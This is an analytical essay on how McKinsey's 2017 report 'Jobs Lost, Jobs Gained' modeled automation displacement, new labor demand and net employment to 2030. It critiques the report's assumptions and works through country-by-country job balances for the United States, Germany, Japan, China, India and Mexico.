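# How "Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" Modeled New Labor Demand and Net Employment to 2030

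## What the report set out to measure

McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) examines whether the world will have enough work for its workers in 2030, after robots and software have taken over part of what people now do. It concludes that if economies keep growing and displaced workers find new jobs quickly, new demand for labor could more than make up for the jobs that automation removes, and most countries could keep their people employed. Even then, in the scenarios it mainly discusses, between 75 million and 375 million people would have to move into a different kind of work.

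The McKinsey Global Institute is the business and economics research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. The firm's partners fund its research, and no outside client commissioned this study. "Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" lists eight authors: James Manyika, Susan Lund, Michael Chui, Jacques Bughin, Jonathan Woetzel, Parul Batra, Ryan Ko and Saurabh Sanghvi. Lund, an economist and partner at the institute, based in Washington, was one of five leaders of the research. The whole team is responsible for the model and its estimates.

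Earlier the same year, in *A Future That Works*, the institute had estimated how much of the world's work machines could take over. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, published in December, adds an estimate of the new work that might appear by 2030. It covers 46 countries that produce almost 90 percent of world GDP. For six of them (China, Germany, India, Japan, Mexico and the United States), chosen to span a range of income levels, it models the net change in employment across more than 800 occupations. The baseline year is 2016, but the data for it are from 2014.

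"Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" states that "the intent of this research is not to forecast." Its figures come from scenarios, which show what would happen if certain assumptions held, and it assigns no probabilities to them. Most of its results use the "midpoint" scenario, which is the middle of a range of adoption speeds, not a judgment about which outcome is most likely.

### The job balance

"Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" compares the number of jobs that automation displaces by 2030, the number that new demand creates by then, and the change in the labor force, meaning the number of people who want work. It measures all three in full-time equivalents (FTEs), and a footnote explains that "jobs" means FTEs. One FTE is the labor of one full-time worker, so two half-time workers make one FTE. Because many people work part-time, the number of people in work is larger than the number of FTEs. The count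 includes freelancers and independent contractors as well as employees.

The three quantities combine into what can be called the job balance:

job balance = jobs created − jobs displaced − change in the labor force

Suppose that in a hypothetical country, new demand creates 30 million jobs and automation displaces 20 million. If the labor force grows by 6 million over the same years, the balance is plus 4 million, and employers will have trouble filling their vacancies. If the labor force grows by 14 million instead, the balance is minus 4 million. If it shrinks by 6 million because more people retire than start work, the balance is plus 16 million. An aging country can therefore end up short of workers even after automation displaces many jobs, while a young country can have too few jobs even with little automation.

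"Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" models job creation from seven sources of demand, called catalysts: rising incomes; health care for aging populations; investment in technology, in infrastructure, in buildings and in energy; and the replacement of unpaid household work by paid services. It uses a separate model to estimate job displacement.

### From automated hours to displaced jobs

"Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" assessed automation by work activity rather than by whole occupation. It split each occupation into the activities that fill its working hours, more than 2,000 different activities in all, and assessed which of them machines could do. It estimated that about half of the world's work activities could be automated with technology that already existed in 2017, a figure McKinsey has since revised. Under 5 percent of occupations consisted wholly of such activities, but in about six out of ten, machines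 could take over at least 30 percent of the activities.

"Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" put the technical limit on automation at half of working hours, but expected actual use to fall well short of that by 2030. Companies have to develop a system for each task, pay for it, and get regulators and customers to accept it. In the model, companies begin automating an activity once automation costs no more than the human labor it would replace. The model then estimates the share of working hours that machines will have taken over by 2030. The report assumes that every automated hour removes one hour of employment, and converts the lost hours into full-time equivalents (FTEs).

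Suppose 1,000 full-time clerks each spend 40 percent of their time processing data (the numbers are made up). If software takes over half of that processing by 2030, it takes over 20 percent of the clerks' hours. The model counts this as 200 fewer clerks, even though each of the 1,000 still has 80 percent of their work to do.

For a whole country, the calculation is the automated share of hours multiplied by the labor force of 2030. In the United States the midpoint share is 23 percent and the 2030 labor force is 166 million:

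0.23 × 166 million ≈ 38 million displaced jobs

"Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" gives a figure of 39 million displaced jobs, slightly more than 23 percent of the projected 2030 labor force. Rounding is enough to explain the difference, since any share between about 23.2 and 23.5 percent would round to 23 and still produce 39 million. Because the percentage applies to the 2030 labor force, the figure is not a count of jobs that existed when the study came out. In a country with a growing labor force, the same percentage of the 2016 workforce would give a smaller number.

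McKinsey Global Institute considers three speeds of automation adoption, using a global 2030 workforce of 2.66 billion full-time equivalents. It estimates how many jobs would be displaced and how many workers would need to change occupational category.

| Speed of automation | Share of work displaced by 2030 | Jobs displaced (FTEs) | Workers who may need to change occupational category |
|---|---|---|---|
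| Slowest | close to 0% | 10 million | under 10 million |
| Midpoint | 15% | 400 million | 75 million (3%) |
| Rapid | 30% | 800 million | 375 million (14%) |

"Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" estimates that 10 million jobs would be displaced by 2030 in its slowest scenario and 800 million in its fastest. This range reflects real uncertainty, but it is hard to plan with. The low figure would hardly be a problem, while the high one would require replacing nearly a third of the world's jobs within fourteen years.

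Rich countries stand to lose a larger share of their work to automation, with midpoint estimates ranging from 9 percent in India to 26 percent in Japan. The main reason is that their wages are higher. A machine that costs the equivalent of ten dollars an hour saves money where workers earn twenty but not where they earn two, so automation pays for itself years earlier in a high-wage country. Some countries also have more of their people in activities that machines handle well. Public Radio of Armenia's *Robots to take 800 million jobs by 2030*, which relays a BBC story, instead attributes the difference to poorer countries having less money to invest in automation. That may well be true, but McKinsey Global Institute's explanation is that where labor is cheap, even an employer with plenty of capital has little reason to replace it.

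### Does an automated hour remove an hour of employment?

Much of the analysis depends on the one-for-one rule, and the authors knew of an exception. Cash machines took over much of what bank tellers used to do. The number of tellers in the United States rose instead of falling in proportion, as the rule implies it should have, because the machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers also spent less of their day handing out cash and more of it dealing with customers.

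The rule leaves out two things that happened with bank tellers. Tellers filled the freed hours with other tasks, and the service became cheaper, so banks supplied more of it and needed more people for the part that machines could not do. The job-creation side of the model does not obviously account for the second effect, since none of the seven catalysts covers extra demand for a particular service that automation has made cheaper. Some of the effect may arrive indirectly, because productivity raises incomes and people spend them, but that spending spreads over the whole economy and need not go to banks.

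The displacement figures are probably too high for occupations that machines take over only in part, which by the report's own estimates is most of them. How much too high is hard to tell. The bank teller example covers one occupation and one machine, and it depended on customers or banks wanting many more branches once branches were cheap. Demand for some services hardly responds to price, and where a machine can do the entire job, a lower price brings more machines but no more workers. Counting automated hours as displaced jobs is a defensible simplification for a model of 800 occupations, and it is easy to understand. But "400 million jobs displaced" then means automated hours equal to 400 million full-time workloads, with many of those hours coming from jobs that continue to exist. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* comes close to this point when it notes that it could have been called *Jobs lost,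 jobs changed, jobs gained*.

### Changing jobs and changing occupations

The last column of the table measures how many displaced workers may need to move to a different occupational category, rather than find another job of the same kind. "Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" sorts occupations into broad categories, including office support, care providers, builders, educators, and people who do physical work in predictable settings. A care worker whose employer needs fewer staff can often move to another employer who needs more, but an office clerk may find that every employer is cutting clerks at once and have to leave the category.

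This also explains why the two columns grow at such different rates. Between the midpoint and the rapid scenario, the number of displaced jobs doubles from 400 million to 800 million, while the number of people who may have to change category rises fivefold, from 75 million to 375 million. If a category has 100 jobs and new demand adds 20, automation can remove 15 and the category still grows, so nobody has to leave it. If automation removes 30, the category shrinks by 10, and ten people must look elsewhere. Once automation removes more jobs than new demand adds, each further lost job pushes somebody out. The estimate therefore depends on how much demand there is. Both the 75 million and the 375 million are based on the lower of the report's two job-creation scenarios, called trendline.

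"Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" compares the coming transitions with the earlier shifts out of farming and manufacturing. Agriculture's share of American employment fell from 60 percent in 1850 to under 5 percent by 1970, and a third of China's workforce left farming between 1990 and 2015. That averages a little under half a percentage point of the workforce a year in the United States and about 1.3 points in China. By the same measure, about 0.2 points a year would change occupational category in the midpoint scenario and about one point in the rapid scenario. Only rapid automation would outpace the American shift out of farming, and even that would be slower than China's. The comparison somewhat understates the difficulty of the coming transition, because much of the move out of farming took place between generations, as farmers' children took other work, whereas a fourteen-year transition would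 affect many people in the middle of their careers.

Press coverage of the 800 million figure left out most of these qualifications. *Robots May Steal As Many As 800 Million Jobs* (Meyer, 2017), published in Fortune on November 29, said machines will take 400 to 800 million of "today's jobs" by 2030. This presents two scenarios as a prediction and a share of the 2030 workforce as a count of existing jobs. The Star's *Robots are coming for jobs of as many as 800 million worldwide* (2017) more carefully said that people "may lose their jobs". But it described the number as more than a fifth of the global labor force, as did *The robots are coming* (Gray, 2017) on the World Economic Forum's site. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* gives the share as 30 percent. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the news stories divided by all the workers in the world, while the report divided by the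 FTEs in its model.

The Armenian version of the BBC story reports that up to 800 million workers "will lose their jobs", and shortly afterwards that one-third of the workforce in countries such as Germany and the United States may need to retrain. The one-third figure belongs with the estimate of people who change occupation, but a reader would naturally take it to be the rich countries' share of the 800 million.

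Hunt Scanlon's *Artificial Intelligence to Transform Workplace Sooner Than Expected* (2017), written for the recruiting trade, led with the smaller range and correctly described it as the number of people, 75 million to 375 million, who "will have to switch occupational categories". The word "will" is too certain, but McKinsey Global Institute is partly to blame. It displays the range as a headline figure for people who "may need to" switch, but writes that they "will need to" in the list of key findings just before it.

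## How the seven sources of new jobs were calculated

New jobs have to make up for the automated hours, and the McKinsey team estimated them by following spending. They projected how much people, companies and governments would spend on each kind of good or service in 2030, worked out how many workers that spending would support, and subtracted the number it supported in 2014:

new jobs = (2030 spending per head × 2030 population × 2030 job multiplier) − (2014 spending per head × 2014 population × 2014 job multiplier)

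In symbols, with *s* for spending per head, *P* for population and *m* for the job multiplier:

ΔJ = (s₂₀₃₀ × P₂₀₃₀ × m₂₀₃₀) − (s₂₀₁₄ × P₂₀₁₄ × m₂₀₁₄)

The job multiplier is the number of jobs that a given amount of spending supports, for instance 50 jobs per $1 million.

Spending per head depends on income. The team took each country's growth in GDP per head as given, so changes in jobs do not affect growth in the model. They then used regressions across 46 countries, with data from 2014 alone, to estimate how spending on each category rises with GDP per head. As a country grows, its spending moves along the fitted line. For example, if countries with twice India's income spend three times as much per head on furniture according to the line, the model triples India's furniture spending per head when Indian incomes double.

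The multipliers come from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry. The team used these tables to count indirect jobs at suppliers. When a family buys a car, for example, it supports jobs at the steel mill and the trucking firm as well as the assembly plant. Some suppliers are abroad, and the model holds each country's share of world exports constant. Finally, the team lowered the 2030 multipliers to account for productivity growth, because $1 million of spending supports fewer workers when each worker produces more.

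In an invented country, 100 million people each spend $200 a year on clothing, or $20 billion in all. At 50 jobs per $1 million, that supports 1.0 million jobs. By 2030, 16 years of productivity growth at 2 percent a year have cut the number of jobs per $1 million from 50 to 36.4. If spending has doubled to $400 per person, the $40 billion total supports about 1.46 million jobs, a gain of about 460,000. But if spending has risen only to $240 per person, a 20 percent increase, employment falls to about 0.87 million.

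With productivity growing at that rate, total spending has to rise by about 37 percent to keep employment where it was. Spending on food often rises by less than that, because people spend a smaller share of their income on it as they get richer. That is why the model shows job losses in Indian farming even though Indians spend more on food.

### The trendline scenario

In the trendline scenario, spending follows the patterns the team observed across countries as they grow richer. The step-up scenario adds investment and a shift of household work into paid jobs. The table gives the global results for both, in millions of full-time equivalents.

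| Source of demand | Trendline | Added by step-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rising incomes | 300–365 | – |
| Health care for aging populations | 50–85 | – |
| Technology | 20–50 | – |
| Buildings | 10–50 | 75–130 |
| Infrastructure | 10–30 | 40–70 |
| Energy | 0–10 | 0–10 |
| Paid services replacing unpaid household work | – | 50–90 |
| Total | 390–590 | 165–300 |

Rising incomes account for between 60 and 77 percent of the trendline total, so most of the estimate depends on the regressions, which use differences between countries at one moment to predict changes within countries over 16 years. This is reasonable for broad patterns. For example, rich countries spend a smaller share of their income on food than poor ones do, and that share also fell in the past as countries grew rich.

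Comparing countries at different income levels works less well where they differ for reasons besides income. American health spending is high partly because American prices are high, so a country that reaches American income may not spend as much on health. A single year of data also cannot show how technology changes what people buy. Many households that bought a smartphone in 2014 were no richer than households in 1994, which had no smartphones to buy. Following the same countries over several decades would test whether their spending changed with income as the comparison predicts.

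"Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" includes education jobs under rising incomes, but estimates them from enrollment and student-teacher ratios. Richer countries tend to keep more of their young people in school and have smaller classes, so they need more teachers. Labor per student therefore rises with income, whereas farming needs less labor per customer as a country gets richer. For example, a hypothetical country that goes from 2 million pupils at 40 per teacher to 3 million at 30 per teacher needs 100,000 teachers instead of 50,000.

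The team estimated new health care jobs from income and the share of people over 65. They expected the world to have at least 300 million more people over 65 in 2030 than in 2014, and older people need more nurses and home aides.

Both estimates depend heavily on public money. In most countries the state pays teachers and much of the medical bill, and rich countries employ more of these workers partly because they collect more tax. As a country grows richer, its government still has to raise the money and decide to spend it on staff, and the formula doesn't include that decision. Aging makes the money harder to raise because there are more patients and fewer taxpayers. I expect the need for these workers to be fairly predictable, but hiring to be much less so.

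The model also holds wages and prices fixed, so it counts the workers that employers would want if neither adjusted. In practice, if demand for nurses exceeds supply, hospitals raise pay and then hire fewer nurses than they had planned. If automation puts clerks out of work, pay falls in the jobs they compete for next, and some employers there hire more people.

The other trendline sources are much smaller. The team expected spending on technology to grow by more than half between 2015 and 2030, with about half of it going to information technology services. But relatively few people work in technology jobs. Buildings and infrastructure together add at most 80 million jobs as countries keep investing in line with their income, and energy adds at most 10 million.

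### What the step-up scenario assumes

The step-up scenario raises the total to between 555 million and 890 million jobs. Buildings account for the largest part of the increase. The team assumed that countries would raise the value of their building stock to 2.3 times annual GDP, the level in the United States. This raises annual building spending from $3.8–5.5 trillion in the trendline to $8.2–9.8 trillion. For infrastructure, the team assumed a stock worth 70.5 percent of GDP, which raises annual spending from $2.1–3 trillion to $4–4.5 trillion.

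Setting a target for a country's stock of buildings creates temporary construction work. For example, a country with a GDP of $1 trillion and buildings worth $1.5 trillion would have to add $800 billion of buildings to reach the American ratio of buildings to GDP. That is about $53 billion a year for 15 years, even if its economy did not grow. The jobs that depended on catching up would end once the country reached that ratio, so some of the step-up construction jobs would exist in 2030 and disappear soon afterward.

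In the step-up scenario, combined spending on buildings and infrastructure is about $6 trillion a year higher than in the trendline scenario. Governments and companies can borrow idle savings to pay for this, which may take little from the rest of the economy in a slump. But in a country near full employment, more investment usually means less of something else, such as household consumption. The step-up scenario adds the construction jobs without reducing the number of jobs created by consumption.

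"Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" used time-use surveys, in which people record how they spend their day, to estimate how much unpaid childcare, cooking and cleaning could become paid work. If ten parents each hand over eight hours of childcare a week, they create work for two full-time carers. But some of those parents will use the free hours to look for a job. If the labor-force projection doesn't include these new job seekers, it will make jobs look more plentiful relative to workers than they would be.

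### What countries have invested since

Transport spending shows no sign of a step-up. The International Transport Forum (ITF), an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, surveys its members on roads, railways and inland waterways. ITF's *Investment in transport infrastructure* (2026) shows an overall decline in spending as a share of GDP between 2012–14 and 2022–24. China's share fell by 0.7 percentage points and Serbia's rose by 1.5, but most countries' shares changed by less than half a point. ITF's earlier *Future transport infrastructure* found that the share fell in over half of the reporting members between 2008–12 and 2018–22. Spending in dollars can still grow while its share of GDP falls, but a country that wants more infrastructure relative to its GDP generally has to raise the share.

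In the same data, investment follows income only loosely. Australia invested around 2 percent of GDP in inland transport in 2022–24, while Ireland invested 0.2 percent. The profits of foreign multinationals inflate Irish GDP and exaggerate the gap, but much of the gap reflects policy. ITF attributes Australia's high figure to a ten-year government program.

India may be an exception to the general decline. New Kerala's *India Ranks Top 5 Globally for Private Infrastructure Investment*, citing the Indian government's Economic Survey, reports that capital expenditure has grown 4.2-fold since the 2018 fiscal year. Worldwide, though, the infrastructure shortage that the step-up scenario was meant to fill remains. According to the World Bank's *Infrastructure Foundations*, the social return on more infrastructure exceeds the cost of financing it in the vast majority of countries.

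PwC's *Global Infrastructure Outlook 2025–50* puts world infrastructure spending at $4.4 trillion in 2024. That is within McKinsey's step-up range, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because PwC uses 2023 prices and counts nine sectors, whereas McKinsey counted transport, water and power.

*Global construction demand set to rise more than 70% by 2050* (2026), from the cement industry's trade association, GCCA, allows a rough check of the estimates for buildings. It forecasts $16.6 trillion of construction in 2050, which implies a little under $9.8 trillion today. McKinsey's estimates for buildings and infrastructure add up to $5.9–8.5 trillion a year in the trendline scenario and $12.2–14.3 trillion in the step-up scenario. The implied current figure is closer to the trendline, and adjusting for inflation since 2017 would probably bring it closer still.

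McKinsey took its energy efficiency scenarios from the International Energy Agency (IEA), whose forecasts include a main scenario and a path that limits warming to two degrees. IEA's *World Energy Investment Outlook* (2014) puts efficiency investment on the two-degree path at $13.5 trillion between 2014 and 2035. IEA's announcement of those results, *World needs $48 trillion in investment to meet its energy needs*, gives about $8 trillion for the main scenario. In the announcement, annual efficiency spending rises from $130 billion to more than $550 billion by 2035 in the main scenario, and to more than $1 trillion on the two-degree path. Steady growth would put 2026 spending at roughly $375 billion in the main scenario and more than $600 billion on the two-degree path. IEA's *World Energy Investment 2026* (2026) puts the actual figure at about $350 billion.

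So efficiency spending is no higher than in the main scenario, and probably lower, since the 2014 scenarios use 2012 dollars. The definitions may also differ. IEA's *Tracking energy investment* counts only the extra cost of efficient equipment over a standard alternative, while the 2014 figures measure efficiency against a 2012 baseline.

Investment in low-carbon energy supply has done far better. The two-degree path required almost $900 billion a year by 2035, about twice the main scenario. Renewable power and nuclear energy together receive about $745 billion in 2026, or perhaps $530 billion in 2012 dollars, which already exceeds the main scenario's level for 2035.

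The number of jobs this money supports is harder to estimate. IEA reports that solar investment rose from $170 billion in 2015 to $400 billion in 2025, while the capacity added each year grew almost tenfold because the cost per gigawatt fell by about 80 percent. A jobs-per-dollar multiplier would show solar employment rising at most 2.4-fold, but installers' work depends on the number of panels, which grew much faster than spending. For electricity grids, the same method would overstate job growth. Grid spending is up nearly 20 percent in 2026, partly because transformers and cables cost more, and a utility that pays more for the same transformer does not need more electricians to install it.

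### Population growth and rising incomes

*Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* seems inconsistent about whether population growth counts toward job creation. A box on method excludes it, while the technical appendix includes it. In the invented clothing country, including growth from 100 million to 120 million people, each spending $400, raises the model's 2030 estimate from 1.46 million jobs to about 1.75 million.

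The appendix makes more sense, because leaving population growth out of job creation would count people added to the labor force as workers but not as consumers. The estimated balance between jobs and workers would then be too pessimistic for countries with growing populations and too optimistic for those with shrinking ones.

The other discrepancy concerns rising incomes, which create 300–365 million jobs in the exhibits but about 250–280 million "net of automation" in the text. If automation explains the difference, using the smaller range in the job balance would subtract automation twice. Lowering the multipliers to account for productivity growth and then subtracting displaced jobs may also count some automation twice, because machines are a major cause of that growth.

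Another possible explanation is that the smaller range covers consumer spending alone and the larger one adds health and education. The two ranges differ by 50 million jobs at the low end and 85 million at the high end, exactly the range for health care in aging populations. This match could be a coincidence, but if the same jobs are counted again under aging, the trendline total is too high and should be 340–505 million.

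"Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" defends its total on the grounds that its list of sources is partial. The list omits kinds of work that do not yet exist and productivity gains that could raise demand, as they did for bank tellers. This is a good reason not to treat the trendline as a ceiling. It supports the step-up scenario much less, because cheaper services alone would not persuade governments and investors to spend another $6 trillion a year on construction.

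## The balance of jobs and workers in six countries

In the trendline scenario, the world gains about as many jobs as automation displaces in the midpoint scenario, or more. But displaced workers cannot easily take jobs in other countries, so the balance has to hold within each country. The table gives figures, in millions of full-time equivalents, for the six countries that "Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" modeled in detail.

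| Country | Jobs displaced (midpoint) | New jobs, trendline | Extra jobs, step-up | Change in labor force | Balance, trendline | Balance, step-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39 | 30 | 10 | +15 | −24 | −14 |
| Germany | 9 | 10 | 1 | −3 | +4 | +5 |
| Japan | 16 | 5 | 1 | −4 | −7 | −6 |
| China | 118 | 231 | 45 | −16 | +129 | +174 |
| India | 57 | 114 | 98 | +138 | −81 | +17 |
| Mexico | 9 | 14 | 6 | +15 | −10 | −4 |

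*Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* gives the figures in the first four columns but not the two balances, which come from applying the job-balance formula to those figures. For the United States on the trendline, the balance is 30 − 39 − 15 = −24 million. Because the inputs are rounded to the nearest million, a balance could be off by a million or two.

In the trendline scenario, only Germany and China have enough jobs for their workers. In the step-up scenario, India also has enough, but the United States, Japan and Mexico still fall short. The six countries together have a net surplus of 11 million jobs in the trendline scenario, but without China, the other five have a combined shortfall of 118 million.

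The formula measures changes since 2014, so a balance of zero means roughly that the gap between jobs and workers is as large as it was that year, not that everyone has work. In 2014, about 6 percent of the American labor force was unemployed.

### Why the countries differ

Dividing trendline jobs by displaced jobs separates the effect of demand from the effect of population. India and China gain about two new jobs for each job automation displaces, Mexico about 1.6, Germany 1.1, the United States 0.8 and Japan 0.3. Changes in the labor force then push some of these countries into surplus and others into shortage.

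McKinsey Global Institute's *Employment growth and decline by occupation*, an interactive chart of the step-up results, lists the occupations in each category. "Predictable physical work" includes dishwashers and food-preparation workers, and "unpredictable physical work" includes farm workers and building cleaners. Some of the category boundaries are odd. For example, the chart puts "IT workers" in office support, which shrinks in rich countries, but computer engineers in technology professionals, which grows.

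In the United States, high wages speed up automation, and the economy does not grow fast enough to replace the lost hours. Another 15 million people join the labor force. Care providers, builders and technology professionals gain the most, while office support and predictable physical work lose the most. The step-up scenario closes less than half the gap between jobs and workers.

**Germany.** Wages give employers as much incentive to automate as in the United States, and new jobs barely outnumber displaced ones. Germany ends up with more jobs than workers because its labor force shrinks. If the labor force grew by 3 million instead of shrinking by 3 million, the trendline scenario would have 2 million fewer jobs than workers. Demand rises for care workers and technology professionals and falls for clerks and production workers.

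**Japan.** Of the six countries, Japan has the largest share of work automated, and its economy grows slowly. Its high wages and large manufacturing sector encourage automation. An aging population creates jobs in care, but factories and offices lose far more jobs than that. The labor force shrinks by 4 million, which offsets only a quarter of the displacement. Extra investment in the step-up scenario adds just 1 million jobs.

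**Mexico.** Mexico gains 15 million workers, as many as the United States gains, with a labor force less than half as large. Growth is too modest to provide jobs for all of them. If the labor force stayed the same size, Mexico would have a surplus of 5 million jobs. Low wages slow automation, but much of the country's factory work is repetitive and well suited to machines. Construction, care and customer service expand, while predictable physical work declines.

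**India.** Low wages keep displacement low. Most kinds of work grow, construction most of all, while farming shrinks. The difficulty is that the labor force grows by 138 million people, or more than a quarter. India needs 81 million of the 98 million extra step-up jobs to break even, so more than four-fifths of the assumed investment and paid household work has to materialize. The report's page on India gives 60 million displaced jobs instead of 57 million. With that figure, India still has a shortfall of 84 million jobs without the step-up jobs and a surplus of 14 million with them.

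**China.** Chinese wages are higher than India's, and automation takes over about 16 percent of the work. But in the trendline scenario, rapid growth creates 231 million jobs, nearly twice the number automation displaces, while the labor force shrinks by 16 million. Richer households want more health care, schooling, shops and restaurants. Farm work and routine factory work decline.

Builders do better in the chart, which includes the step-up investment, than they would on the trendline.

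### What a surplus of 129 million jobs means

"Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained" shows 129 million more jobs than workers in China because wages in its model never adjust to bring labor demand and supply together. China could not have this surplus, since unfilled jobs produce no output and pay no wages.

The 118 million displaced jobs are about 16 percent of China's projected labor force, implying a labor force of about 740 million. So the trendline requires about 17 percent more labor than China will have. Without those workers, China could reach the assumed GDP only if each worker produced about 17 percent more than modeled, which would require productivity to grow about one percentage point a year faster for 16 years. Otherwise, GDP will be lower and many of the 231 million jobs won't be created.

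A labor shortage would probably both speed up automation and prevent some jobs from being created. Employers who can't find staff raise pay, and higher pay makes more machines worth buying. If that doubled the number of jobs displaced in China, as moving from the midpoint to the rapid automation scenario does worldwide, the trendline surplus would fall from 129 million jobs to 11 million. Some restaurants and shops would also never open, because their owners couldn't afford the wages needed to attract staff.

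The surplus is therefore best read as upward pressure on wages. It suggests that Chinese workers as a group would be in a strong position, but it is much less informative about whether a particular displaced factory worker could do the available jobs.

In the trendline scenario, India's shortfall of 81 million jobs may lead to poor jobs more than to unemployment. Few people there can afford to be unemployed, so most of the 81 million would take informal work or stay on family farms, and pay would fall.

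### Can new occupations fill the gap?

The United States, Japan and Mexico are still short of jobs in the step-up scenario. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* brings them into rough balance by assuming that 8 to 9 percent of the 2030 workforce will be in occupations that do not yet exist. This adds about 15 million jobs in the United States, 5 million in Japan and 6 million in Mexico. The United States then has a surplus of about 1 million jobs, Japan a shortfall of about 1 million and Mexico a surplus of about 2 million.

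The United States, Mexico and Japan need both the allowance and the step-up to have enough jobs. On the trendline, the allowance alone would leave the United States 9 million jobs short, Mexico 4 million and Japan 2 million. It would not close India's gap of 81 million jobs either, because 8 to 9 percent of the Indian workforce is between 50 and 57 million jobs.

The percentage comes from the economist Jeffrey Lin's *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2011), which measured new work through revisions to official job classifications. Lin compared successive editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, a US government catalogue of jobs, and of the occupation lists used in the census. Titles that appeared in a later edition but not an earlier one were candidates for new work, and Lin then used census records to identify the people doing it. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* took from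 this research the figure that about 0.5 percent of American workers enter new kinds of work each year, which comes to 8 percent over 16 years.

The rate depends heavily on how one counts new occupations. In 2015 about 13 percent of American workers held jobs with titles that had emerged since 1970, an average of 0.3 percent of the workforce a year. *New Frontiers*, a paper coauthored by the labor economist David Autor, uses a much finer list of job titles and a longer period, and finds that about 60 percent of American employment in 2018 was in titles introduced after 1940, an average of nearly 0.8 percent a year. Over 16 years in the United States, the lower rate gives about 8 million jobs in new occupations and the higher rate about 20 million. The step-up balance would then range from minus 6 million to plus 6 million.

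Some of the disagreement is about which jobs count as new. A revised catalogue of job titles may split an old job in two or rename it. Naked Capitalism's *The Geography and Determinants of ‘New Work’ in the United States* (2024) presents research by Kim and coauthors, who try to address this by using language-processing software to find titles whose meaning differs from that of existing ones. This should be better at screening out renamed jobs, but it still measures whether work is new, not whether the economy has more of it.

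#### New occupations and additional jobs

Lin's research shows what share of workers do new kinds of work, but not that total employment is higher by that share. This distinction matters more for the job balance than the exact rate does. If eight typists in a town with 100 jobs become web designers and nobody replaces them as typists, 8 percent of the town's workers are in a new occupation, but the town still has 100 jobs. The same 8 percent could appear in a town where employment was falling.

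The allowance for new occupations adds to labor demand only if those occupations create demand that the seven catalysts do not already include. This is doubtful for much of the work, because the model derives jobs from spending, regardless of their titles. If hospitals in 2030 employ a new kind of specialist in dementia care, the estimate for aging populations already includes the spending that pays for the specialist, so adding the job under new occupations would count it twice.

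Autor's more recent research suggests that this overlap is substantial. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) compares new work with ordinary growth in existing occupations, using American census records from 1940 and 1950 and survey data from 2011 to 2023. The MIT Stone Center's summary of the same title separates new work linked to technological change from other new work, which generally reflects changing tastes, incomes and demographics. McKinsey's catalysts include rising incomes, aging and technology spending.

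People who buy a new service usually spend less on something else unless their income rises. The model fixes income growth, so new products can't raise total spending. They can still raise employment if they use more labor per dollar than whatever they replace. A family that spends less on furniture and more on a personal trainer probably supports more work, but spending that money on a new software subscription may well support less.

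*New Frontiers* provides the best case for counting at least part of the allowance. It uses patents to distinguish innovations that complement what workers in an occupation produce from innovations that automate their tasks. Complementary innovations tend to produce new job titles and raise demand for workers in the occupation, while automating innovations tend to reduce that demand. So new work is more than relabeling, and it can offset automation. But the comparison is between occupations, and an occupation can grow by drawing spending and workers from others. The paper also finds that automation's negative effect on demand has grown stronger over the last four decades, while the positive effect of complementary innovations has not. An allowance based on a steady historical rate leaves out that change.

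The estimate for the United States should probably include some jobs in new occupations, but considerably fewer than 15 million. Counting half of them would leave the country 6 to 7 million jobs short, even after the step-up.

#### An American rate in other countries

New work is spread unevenly even within the United States. Lin found that workers were more likely to be in new work in cities that already had many college graduates and a wide variety of industries. *Innovation, Cities, and New Work* (Lin 2007), an earlier version of the research, attributed 50 percent of the variation in new work between metropolitan areas to the initial share of graduates and 20 percent to industrial diversity. A national average is therefore a poor guide to many American cities, and a worse one to Mexico, which has a much smaller share of graduates. If new occupations appeared in Mexico at half the American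 rate, they would add 3 million jobs instead of 6 million, and the country would end up about 1 million jobs short.

The allowance should include only work that is new everywhere. A developing country may have more existing occupations left to adopt, such as a job that is routine in Chicago but new in Oaxaca. The trendline already covers these jobs, because it moves each country toward the spending patterns of richer ones and the jobs that go with them.

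Japan has plenty of graduates, so Lin's findings give less reason to lower its rate. Its aging workforce may be the bigger obstacle, because Autor and colleagues find that younger and more educated workers do a disproportionate share of new work. Their data are all American, so the finding may not hold in Japan, but assuming an average rate is still questionable for a country with few young workers.

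They found that new work pays more than comparable existing work, and according to the MIT Stone Center, this premium shrinks as more people acquire the skills. The premium is four times as large for new work linked to technological change. This suggests that employers initially struggle to find people with the right expertise. A displaced clerk may eventually learn it, but the jobs would be hardest to fill when they are new.

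### Rapid automation

All of these balances use midpoint automation. In the rapid scenario, machines displace 73 million jobs in the United States, 30 million in Japan and 18 million in Mexico. Even with the step-up and the full allowance for new occupations, all three countries fall well short. For the United States:

30 + 10 + 15 − 73 − 15 = −33 million

The same calculation gives minus 15 million for Japan and minus 7 million for Mexico. Japan's gap is about a quarter of its labor force, and the American gap is about a fifth of the US labor force.

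Doubling displacement would also remove much of the margin in the other three countries. Germany would be 4 million jobs short in the step-up scenario, and new occupations would add about 3 million jobs, not quite enough to close the gap. India would be 40 million jobs short before counting new occupations and would need them to break even. Only China would still have enough jobs on the trendline.

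*Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* argues that faster automation would also raise productivity, and with it incomes and the demand for labor. The balances above leave out this effect because they combine rapid automation with the same economic growth as before, so to that extent they understate the demand for labor.

With 33 million too few jobs for a labor force of 166 million, the United States would have work for about 133 million people. Employing everyone would require roughly 25 percent more demand, if each worker produced the same amount. The economy would have to grow about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than the model assumes for 16 years.

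Such an increase is conceivable. McKinsey's *A Future That Works* estimated that automation could add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points a year to global productivity growth. The American economy would need the top of that range, and all of it would have to be in addition to the growth already in the trendline. But the estimate assumed that displaced workers would return to work and be as productive as before, so it isn't evidence that they would find jobs. If many of them stayed unemployed, the economy would lose their output and much of their spending, and growth would fall short of the rate needed to hire them.

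## Whether full employment follows

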